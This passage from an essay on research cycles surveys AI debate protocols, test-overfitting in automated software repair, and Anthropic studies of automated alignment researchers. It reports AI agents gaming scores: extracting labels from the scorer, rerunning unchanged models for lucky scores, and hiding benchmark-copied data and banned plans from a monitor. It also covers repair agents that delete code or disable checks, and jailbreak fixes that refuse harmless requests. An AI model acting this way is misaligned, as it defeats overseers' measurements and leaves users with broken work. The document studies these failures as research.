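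The protocol also leaves out arguments that are too long to write down. An AI system may solve a problem quickly using concepts that people don't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can judge may then be far too long for the system to produce. If its length were the cube of the length of the AI's own reasoning, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. Splitting the problem into parts and examining only some of them, as in the original debates, would avoid this length but allow obfuscated arguments again.

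### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to splitting problems and changed who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

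Suppose Alice's conclusion requires all of 1,000 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99.9% probability of being true. Alice has no advantage over him on average, whichever subclaim she picks, so she gains nothing from hiding the error.

But suppose all 1,000 are true, and Alice can prove any of them. Bob can still give each one a probability of 99.9%. That leaves room for one error, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion, and Alice can only show that he was wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. An honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If her conclusion rests on 1,000 tests and would still hold if a few hundred failed, Bob has to give low probabilities to hundreds of tests to cast doubt on it. She can then easily find one where he is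 badly wrong.

An honest prover can beat any estimator if her argument is stable and she can solve its subclaims. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, even if her argument is unstable, with computing effort comparable to hers. His probabilities only need to be good enough that she can't tell them from the correct ones, and the proof constructs them by repeatedly playing the prover against herself. Debate therefore needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. The repair stops obfuscated arguments from winning, but it also makes some honest arguments lose.

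The safety guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still get away with lying on a few, which ARC's worst-case standard wouldn't allow. Bob's strategy also has to fit the particular Alice he faces, which makes training harder to rely on.

The July 2026 version of the paper reports that an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The old definition used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is given the others), and the new one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. These can be very different in an obfuscated argument. If exactly one of two subclaims is false, each may have a 50% chance of being true, but once you know that one is true, the other must be false. By contrast, the 2023 theorem about uncertain human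 judgements had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

### Counting how many errors it takes

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). After Alice splits her claim, Bob can either choose a subclaim to debate next or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

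In the example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that only 50 papers meet both conditions, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. He instead objects that the argument is too sensitive to one lie, and he wins.

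Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this to other ways of combining subclaims. Bob can choose subclaims so that his chance of catching a false one is at least 1/ρ. In the case of the 66 papers, ρ is 4. If Alice splits her claim three times with ρ = 4 each time, there could be 99³, or 970,299, subclaims at the bottom. Bob still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie all the way down, and over 300 repetitions he would catch her more than 99% of the time.

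This does not help the argument from logic. Both of its claims must be true at every level, so ρ is 2, and after 20 levels Bob's chance is one in 2²⁰, the same as if he picked one of the 1,048,576 claims at random.

The new protocol closes both gaps in the 2025 guarantee. It works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for either debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgements as a black box needs at least ρ^d of them, up to a constant factor, to find a flaw after d levels. Such a protocol can use a person's answer to any question but has no information about how the answers relate to each other. Better rules alone therefore can't deal with sensitive arguments, and researchers would have to assume something about human judgement.

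Methods without a second debater also need assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate (2026)* has a single AI prove its answers to computations that consult human judgement. Li and colleagues describe work of this kind that requires either that the computation tolerate errors in a small fraction of the human answers or that those answers have a particular algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of a small ρ. The second is the sort of extra assumption that their lower bound makes necessary, though it is hard to see why people's opinions would satisfy it.

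### What happens when models debate

Recent experiments with language models give debate some support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two ways of training models on mathematics with another model as the judge. When a single model learned to please the judge, its scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models debated, scores and accuracy rose together. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues its case without an opponent. Debate did better on code, logic and mathematics, provided the judge was capable enough. One pair that met this condition had Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

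Instead of training, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* generates several attempts and keeps the best, which takes less compute. With ten attempts, accuracy rose by 20–40%. More rounds of debate helped when the debaters had begun to exploit the judge. But improving both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving the proposer against a fixed critic. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having any critic, whereas the theorems concern two opponents who both play optimally.

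A rise in average accuracy doesn't show how a debater would handle a deliberately obfuscated argument. The test closest to the theory had less encouraging results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover–estimator game on long texts with checkable answers, and they report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

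Other objections concern things the theorems aren't meant to guarantee. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can win with acceptable statements and still choose among them to convey hidden information, which can add up over many rounds. The theorems also use human judgement as the standard of truth, so they don't help where people are reliably wrong. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

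### Whether the problem got smaller

On a favourable reading, the repairs made a vague difficulty precise. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano could only say that they saw no way to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. By 2026 researchers had a number for how badly a few errors can damage an argument, a protocol that works when that number is small, and a proof that no change of rules can do much better without further assumptions. A breaker can't defeat this protocol by inventing another obfuscated argument, because the theorem also covers arguments nobody has constructed. This resembles the best repairs to Euler's formula, where the new condition came from the step of the proof that had failed.

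A less favourable reading is that the difficulty has moved into the assumptions. In 2020 the reader had already pointed to arguments short enough to write out, and Barnes and Christiano had already said that robust arguments were safe. The later theorems make these exceptions precise and show how to use them efficiently, but they don't cover the arguments that caused the problem, which may be the ones that matter most. If an AI system is safe only when none of 1,000 possible failures can occur, one false subclaim in 1,000 overturns the conclusion. A protocol that rejects every argument of this kind won't accept a false one, but it can't confirm that the system is safe.

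The first reading seems right about the research. The cycle didn't stall, because its later rounds produced general conditions and a limit on what further rounds of the same type could achieve. But the second reading applies to anyone who wants to use debate today, because the theorems don't establish how many important questions have an argument with a small ρ. To find out, someone would have to break real safety arguments into subclaims and work out how many would have to be false before the conclusion changed.

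## Software repair: patches that pass the test and leave the bug

Programmers can often find out whether a repair removed the root cause of a bug by running the repaired program on cases that whoever wrote the repair never saw. A crash is also an unambiguous counterexample. Researchers have built programs that repair other programs, which has let people check hundreds of automatic repairs to see which ones removed the bug.

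Programmers call any change to the code a patch, even one that removes the root cause, so researchers who study automatic repair use two more specific terms. A plausible patch passes the available tests, while a correct patch makes the program do what its developers intended.

Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the first, so it returns 3 when given 3 and 5. If that is the only failing test, "when the numbers are 3 and 5, return 5" is a plausible patch. It overfits, meaning that it fits the tests instead of the behaviour they were supposed to check. The patched program still fails on a variant such as 4 and 6, for which it returns 4.

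### Repair by deletion

Early repair programs changed the code, ran the developers' tests and kept the changes that passed. One of them was GenProg, whose creators reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches from GenProg and two similar programs.

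| Program | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its patches weren't even plausible, because many tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not that its output was right. For bugs in the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched copy, so a patch that made the script crash could count as a success.

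Nearly all the plausible patches removed part of the program or made the program stop before reaching that part. They often passed the tests because one test triggered the fault in some feature and no test needed the feature to work. One such patch left a compression program unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from an image library, which reopened a security hole from an earlier version.

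Qi and colleagues then built a program called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Fan Long, a co-author, recalled in a later talk that the team had planned to present a new repair algorithm, but reviewers' comments led them to study whether patches were correct instead.

They also tried giving GenProg better counterexamples. After correcting the test scripts, they added a test that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all plausible but wrong. When they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

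One possible reason is that GenProg couldn't express the correct patches. Another repair program, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. Better tests can't help a repair program find a patch it can't express, just as more false alarms didn't help the verifier that couldn't state a fact about a whole array.

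To get correct patches, researchers mainly generated more test inputs, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness in Program Repair* (2020). Some later tried to predict from the code change itself whether a patch was correct.

### Fixes written by language models

Language models can write far more varied fixes than GenProg could, and many of those fixes are correct. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real problems from Python projects and tests their fixes automatically. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing fixes from three systems.

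The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the plausible fixes failed. They then had a language model write tests that would pass with either the developers' fix or the system's, but not both. These tests showed that 29.6% of the plausible fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes.

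A different fix isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the different fixes by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this they estimated that about 11% of all plausible fixes were wrong. In one case, a mathematics library sometimes reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The system's fix switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so the library accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

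Expert reviewers reject many more fixes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had adopted.

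Half is too high an estimate of how often the bug remains, because maintainers also rejected fixes for poor style. The agents also could not respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues' 11% is closer to a measure of correctness, though it counts only the mistakes that their tests and inspection could reveal.

### When the crash stops

Security flaws are a harder test, because a program may crash far from the mistake that caused it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, describe a flaw in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes passed on a list of values in the wrong form, and the part that runs the program crashed when it tried to read the list. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but other routines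 could still fail on the same malformed lists, and some inputs now produced wrong answers without crashing.

*PatchBench* contains 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, all chosen because the cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report. An agent receives the code, the report and one input that triggers the crash. Shen and colleagues prepared a reference fix for each flaw by hand to decide whether the agent's fix removed the cause. They discarded flaws for which the developers' published fix had missed the root cause.

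Fuzzers, which try large numbers of altered inputs, then searched for other inputs that crashed the original program but not the version with the reference fix. A ten-minute search near the original crash found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw. An agent's fix had to stop all of these crashes, give the same output as the reference fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests.

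| Agent and model | Stops the reported crash | Stops the related crashes too | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The number of reported crashes an agent stops is a poor guide even to which agent is better. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of them than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

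Codex produced 81 fixes that stopped the reported crash but failed later validation, and 41 of them were incomplete local checks like the one in mruby. In other cases, agents removed the symptom by changing what the program does. One deleted a block of a network-monitoring program because the crash happened inside it, as GenProg might have done. Fixes that rejected too many harmless inputs were less common, because agents usually made their checks too narrow.

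When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Agents rarely spent the full budget, presumably because they stopped once the only crash they had been given no longer occurred.

The benchmark leaves out flaws whose crash reports point straight to the cause, so the results would look better on a random sample. But a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex fixes that passed every check still left the root cause partly in place, which would lower its 59.2% to about 55%.

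Agents may also have remembered some fixes from their training data, in which case the tests weren't really held out. On an older benchmark of public flaws, about a quarter of agents' fixes were nearly the same as the developers' published ones. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of each program and rewrote the surrounding code, and such close matches almost disappeared.

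Several other studies combine security tests with tests of normal behaviour. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a fix that stopped an attack on a login system but broke ordinary logins. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which concerns software built around language models, an average of 72.3% of fixes passed only the security tests or only the functional ones. One fix blocked dangerous keywords and so rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach". *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each crashing input ten times and adds the test the developers wrote for their own fix.

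### DARPA's competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and fixing flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 of the organisers' 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found real, unplanted flaws. DARPA counts 18, with 11 patched, but *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25, with 12 patched.

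The organisers tested each patch on the crashing inputs found by every team. The inputs from other teams served as a held-out test that the organisers didn't have to write. They also made small deductions for wrong submissions. A team with half its submissions wrong lost 6% of its score on that challenge. RoboDuck finished third but would have come second without these deductions.

After the competition, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the planted flaws, each with an input that triggered it. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an old model. The agents produced 110 patches that passed every automatic check. Two reviewers then spent two person-weeks examining each patch by hand, and rejected 20 of the 53 from one agent and 26 of the 57 from the other. For flaws that made a program run forever, a common mistake was to limit the number of repetitions instead of finding out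 why the loop never ended.

Most of the competing systems did better than this. The winner, Atlantis, got 83.8% of its patches right, and Buttercup, which came second, got 79.2%. Artiphishell had no wrong patches, perhaps partly because it fuzzed each patch for five minutes before submitting it, though Zhang and colleagues warn that it may also have patched easier flaws. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain got only 31.7% and 23.3% right, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. The more accurate systems tended to try to break their own patches before submitting them, by testing them on several crashing inputs, fuzzing them or having a model criticise them.

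### Attackers as breakers

People also leave root causes in place when they fix software. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete security fixes in three popular Python packages (PyYAML, Pillow and Django), each of which led to another reported vulnerability. Attackers have good reason to look for these fixes because they can see from the first patch where the developers found a mistake.

Zero-days are flaws that attackers use before the developers have a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), from Google's security team Project Zero, reports that 25% of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already made public. WeLiveSecurity (2021) puts the count at six out of 24 and describes an Internet Explorer flaw that was a variant of three earlier ones, all of which attackers had used. Some attackers needed to change only a line or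 two of their old code.

Stone (2022) found that at least nine of 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Four of them were variants of zero-days from the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2022's Zero-Days Are Variants of Previous Vulnerabilities* (2022). For all of 2022, Google (2023) counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days, or 41%.

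The rise from 25% to 41% may not mean that patching got worse. The numbers are small, they include only detected attacks, and the 2020 figure counts "closely related" flaws while the later ones count variants. The figures also don't show that 41% of patches fail. Attackers choose the easiest way in, so an incomplete patch is much more likely to appear in these figures than a complete one. But the flaws attackers choose are the ones that matter to defenders, and in 2022 many of those had supposedly been fixed.

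### Removing a class of bugs

Root-cause analysis means working back from a failure to the mistake that made it possible. Project Zero publishes these analyses for individual zero-days. Stone explains in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) that the team shares its work to make attacks more expensive. In the next step, variant analysis, people search the rest of the code for the same mistake before attackers do.

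In the AI Cyber Challenge, the program shadowsocks had five flaws of the same type in different parts of one large function. Three of the systems patched flaws there without having an input that triggered them, because some had recognised the pattern and fixed all five places together. In the cake example, this would mean checking for every ingredient Ada might want after seeing only the cherries.

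A more thorough repair is to use a language that prevents the mistake. In C and C++, programmers must make sure themselves that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for its data. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent this in ordinary code, either by rejecting the program or by checking as it runs. A programmer can still miscalculate the length of a list, but the program then stops with an error instead of overwriting other data. This is closer to cut-and-choose, since nobody has to list the places where the mistake might occur.

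Memory-safe languages could make a large difference, because the vast majority of the zero-days detected in 2020 relied on corrupting memory, according to Stone. But programs written in them have other faults. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted 23 flaws in Java programs, including infinite loops and ways to reach files outside the permitted folder. Ordinary fuzzing, which tries random inputs, found only four of them, compared with 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs. The Java flaws were harder to find this way, but the figures don't measure how common each kind of flaw is, because the organisers chose them.

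Defences against a whole method of attack have a similar limit. The number of zero-days in web browsers fell in 2022, and Google gives new browser defences as one reason, though it thinks they may also have pushed attackers towards other software. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the defences, because attackers were already turning to methods that don't require the victim to click on anything, and these usually target something other than the browser.

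### What conceptual research lacks

These studies could measure the difference between a patch and a root-cause repair because anyone can run a program and see whether it crashes. A fuzzer can find dozens of variants in ten minutes, and no one has to decide whether each is coherent. In philosophy or alignment theory, a person or a model has to think up each variant, and others have to agree about what it shows. Alignment experiments are in between, since researchers can at least run an AAR's method on new data, even if the AAR fitted it to a benchmark.

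Shen and colleagues also had a correct answer to compare with. ELK has no reference solution, so nobody can check a proposal by comparing its behaviour with one. A programmer facing a new security flaw has no reference fix either. For that case, Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the repaired program with the faulty one, but this can count a correct fix as wrong if the fix changes the program's behaviour on purpose.

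Even in software, people can disagree about the root cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) presents an agent designed to look for root causes, but reports that there is no reliable ground truth for judging whether it found them. To check whether a fix removed the cause, someone must first identify the cause, which was the agent's task. Programmers can at least search a finite body of code for it, whereas a false assumption in a theory may be unstated, as Cauchy's was.

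The check on normal behaviour is easier to borrow. Baltzer's suggestion that a polyhedron is anything that satisfies Euler's formula has the same fault as GenProg's deletions, because it eliminates every failure by defeating the formula's purpose. Researchers can catch this fault by writing down, before the repair, some cases that the proposal must still handle. For ELK, one such case is an ordinary day at the vault, when nobody has touched the cameras and the reporter has to report that the diamond is there.

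## Automated alignment researchers as builders

Alignment researchers, too, can use held-out tests when repairing a model's behaviour. In two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, automated alignment researchers (AARs) acted as the builders in this kind of research. Test scores took the place of a breaker, and when a method scored badly, the agents changed it and resubmitted it.

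### One score to raise

In the first study, from April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. In this problem, a weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn as much as it can from those labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

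Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had developed their methods on a chat-judging task, so the researchers tried two of them on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. Anthropic thinks the trial may have been too simple, but also says the agents tend to exploit features of their particular models and datasets.

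The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs and read off the result. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing their answer to only one test question and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

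Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test environment, the agents found new ones. In this cycle the researchers were the builders, repairing a scoring system, and the agents were the breakers. The tricks look very different, but their shared root cause is that the score could rise without the strong model learning anything from the weak one. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

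Held-out tests didn't always help either. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on problems the researchers had chosen to be different, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on it. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

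### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study with much better protection against shortcuts. The study covered ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), each shown by a small open model. The agents had to find a training method that reduced the failure.

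Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any score for it. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. Another rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.

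Each failure had three to five visible benchmarks. The agents knew what these measured and how well they were doing, but never saw the questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If one share is zero or negative, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't win by patching one benchmark and ignoring the rest. A method also had to pass tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, which kept agents from reducing a failure by ruining the model.

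The agents couldn't optimise for the two further tests. One was a hidden benchmark for each failure. The other was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst thing the tested model does.

| Failure | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (pursuing a proxy for the goal) | 96% | Text adventures where points conflict with ethics |
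| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | A model that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | An unseen type of disguise |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people, with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | European data protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a visible benchmark |
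| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

Some hidden benchmarks were much stricter tests than others. For power seeking, the model only had to play different games of the same kind, while for prompt injection it had to switch from answering text to using tools.

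### More than patches

The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best hidden score and used it to train a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size. The gains held up in the larger models. The audits are a cleaner test of these methods, because the hidden benchmarks had been used to choose them. In the audits, the trained models were safer than the originals on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

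These results are good evidence that the repairs were more than patches. A patch would have taught the model to handle only the visible benchmarks, so it should have failed on at least some of the new ones.

The variety of visible benchmarks seems to have been essential. When the researchers scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on one of the other benchmarks and −11.9% on another, where it made the model worse. They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team raised its own benchmark score, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was within 0.03 of zero. The agents didn't need to cheat to get these results, because they found patches that were enough to raise the scores.

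The easiest patch for jailbreaks was to refuse more requests of all kinds. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted. In the worst cases, a model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. The rejected methods had the same fault as GenProg's deletions, and the researchers caught it the same way, by deciding in advance what the model must still be able to do.

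A higher score on several benchmarks didn't always mean safer behaviour either. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard, with lower audit scores indicating safer behaviour. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 8.7, 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all the benefit came from reaching the middle. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure and don't draw a firm conclusion, but agents may have worked for many rounds to gain points that made little difference to how the models behaved.

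The study also includes an early attempt to repair a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. However, the agent was optimising its Petri score directly, so the audit wasn't a held-out test in this case.

### What the repairs cost

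Another Claude model rated the complexity of the methods, which grew over the course of a run on all ten failures. A simple method might train on one dataset, while a very complex one had six or more interacting parts. Later methods also scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so some of the extra parts may have done little. In the April study, complexity levelled off while scores kept rising. Wen and colleagues report that the agents in that study usually tested which parts of a method helped and removed most of the ones that didn't.

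The agents working on a failure also tended to settle on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea from an existing paper. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one of two answers. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

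Convergence doesn't prove that a cycle has stalled, because the agents may have converged on the right approach. On two failures, they switched to another approach once it did better. But sycophancy was also the failure on which they closed the smallest share of the gap, and refining one approach can't show whether a different one would have worked better. The researchers reran two of the searches and accepted only methods that a judge found surprising. In audits, the new winner for power seeking was much safer than the earlier one, but the new winner for sycophancy was less safe.

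A further experiment on sycophancy shows that results depend heavily on what the builder can propose. When the researchers allowed only ordinary training on example answers, with almost any data the agents chose, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This was the lowest result of any run, even though the agents tried the most methods. Allowing one more technique, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of another version of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%, and removing all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern resembles the ten-switch lock, where being able to guess the empty set helped more than a thousand extra rounds.

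The clearest side effect of the winning methods was worse instruction following. Scores fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. None of the drops was large enough to fail the capability check, which rejected a method only if the trained model's confidence interval lay entirely below the original's. With 200 test prompts, the score could fall by about 11 to 13 points before this happened.

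Any one of these drops could be chance, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. The actual odds are less extreme because the ten tests used the same prompts and only five original models, but a real decline is still much more likely than bad luck. The same reasoning is part of the case for trusting the improvements on all ten hidden benchmarks, so it would be inconsistent to accept the improvements and dismiss the drops.

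### The best of 150 scores

After the runs, Claude models searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it had made training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to hide this from the monitor, and in eight it had disguised a banned plan. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

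One agent described its situation as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting an unchanged model can raise an agent's best score because scores vary by chance. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on a 200-question benchmark. Its scores average 60%, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the agent keeps the best one.

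| Submissions | Expected best score | Apparent share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 13% |
| 50 | 68% | 19% |
| 150 | 69% | 23% |

A graph of the best score so far would rise quickly and then level off, as it might if the agent were making real progress. If someone then tested the winner on 200 new questions, they should expect it to score 60% again.

The August study had roughly 150 scored methods per failure and around 200 questions per benchmark, but luck probably had a smaller effect there than in the example. Real models answer many questions the same way every time, which reduces the noise. Taking the geometric mean of three benchmarks also helps, because only about one in eight unimproved models would beat its old score on all three by chance. In the example, this lowers the expected best result of 150 methods from 23% to roughly 12%. The agents closed between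 26% and 96% of the gap, and luck on the visible benchmarks wouldn't carry over to a hidden one.

Luck affects the comparison between the agents and people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues say this biases the agents' figure upwards and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

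Resubmission can take over a run completely when the scores are noisier. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that a language model graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. One agent restarted with an empty memory and began collecting new data, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place. Explaining the real goal may not be enough to prevent this. A commenter had told Claude that only a hidden test set mattered and that the visible scores were a proxy, yet Claude's last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds.

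In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost immediately, which unintentionally left the run without a useful score. The agents then devised their own harder tests and used them to improve the methods. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the run.

### Winning a round without a benchmark

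A theoretical proposal usually has no score. Suppose an AI builder has to answer the picture trick from the vault example. It could try to survive the next round in any of these ways, none of which makes the reporter honest.

| What the builder does | Example of a "repair" |
|---|---|
| Fits the known counterexample | Train the reporter on footage that includes pictures of diamonds |
| Stays vague | Require the reporter to be "suitably sensitive to tampering" |
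| Adds special cases | List pictures, mirrors and screens as things to ignore |
| Hides the failing assumption | Train on "verified" footage, which helps only if people can spot every trick |
| Makes the proposal too complex to break | Combine forty penalties that all affect each other |

Researchers have repeatedly observed AI builders fitting the known cases. The agents with a single benchmark did this, as did many software-repair programs and agents. Special cases are also well documented, as in the list-like definitions from Drucker and Mahowald's experiment. The growing complexity of the methods in the August study is weaker evidence of them, because a method with more parts doesn't necessarily have more exceptions.

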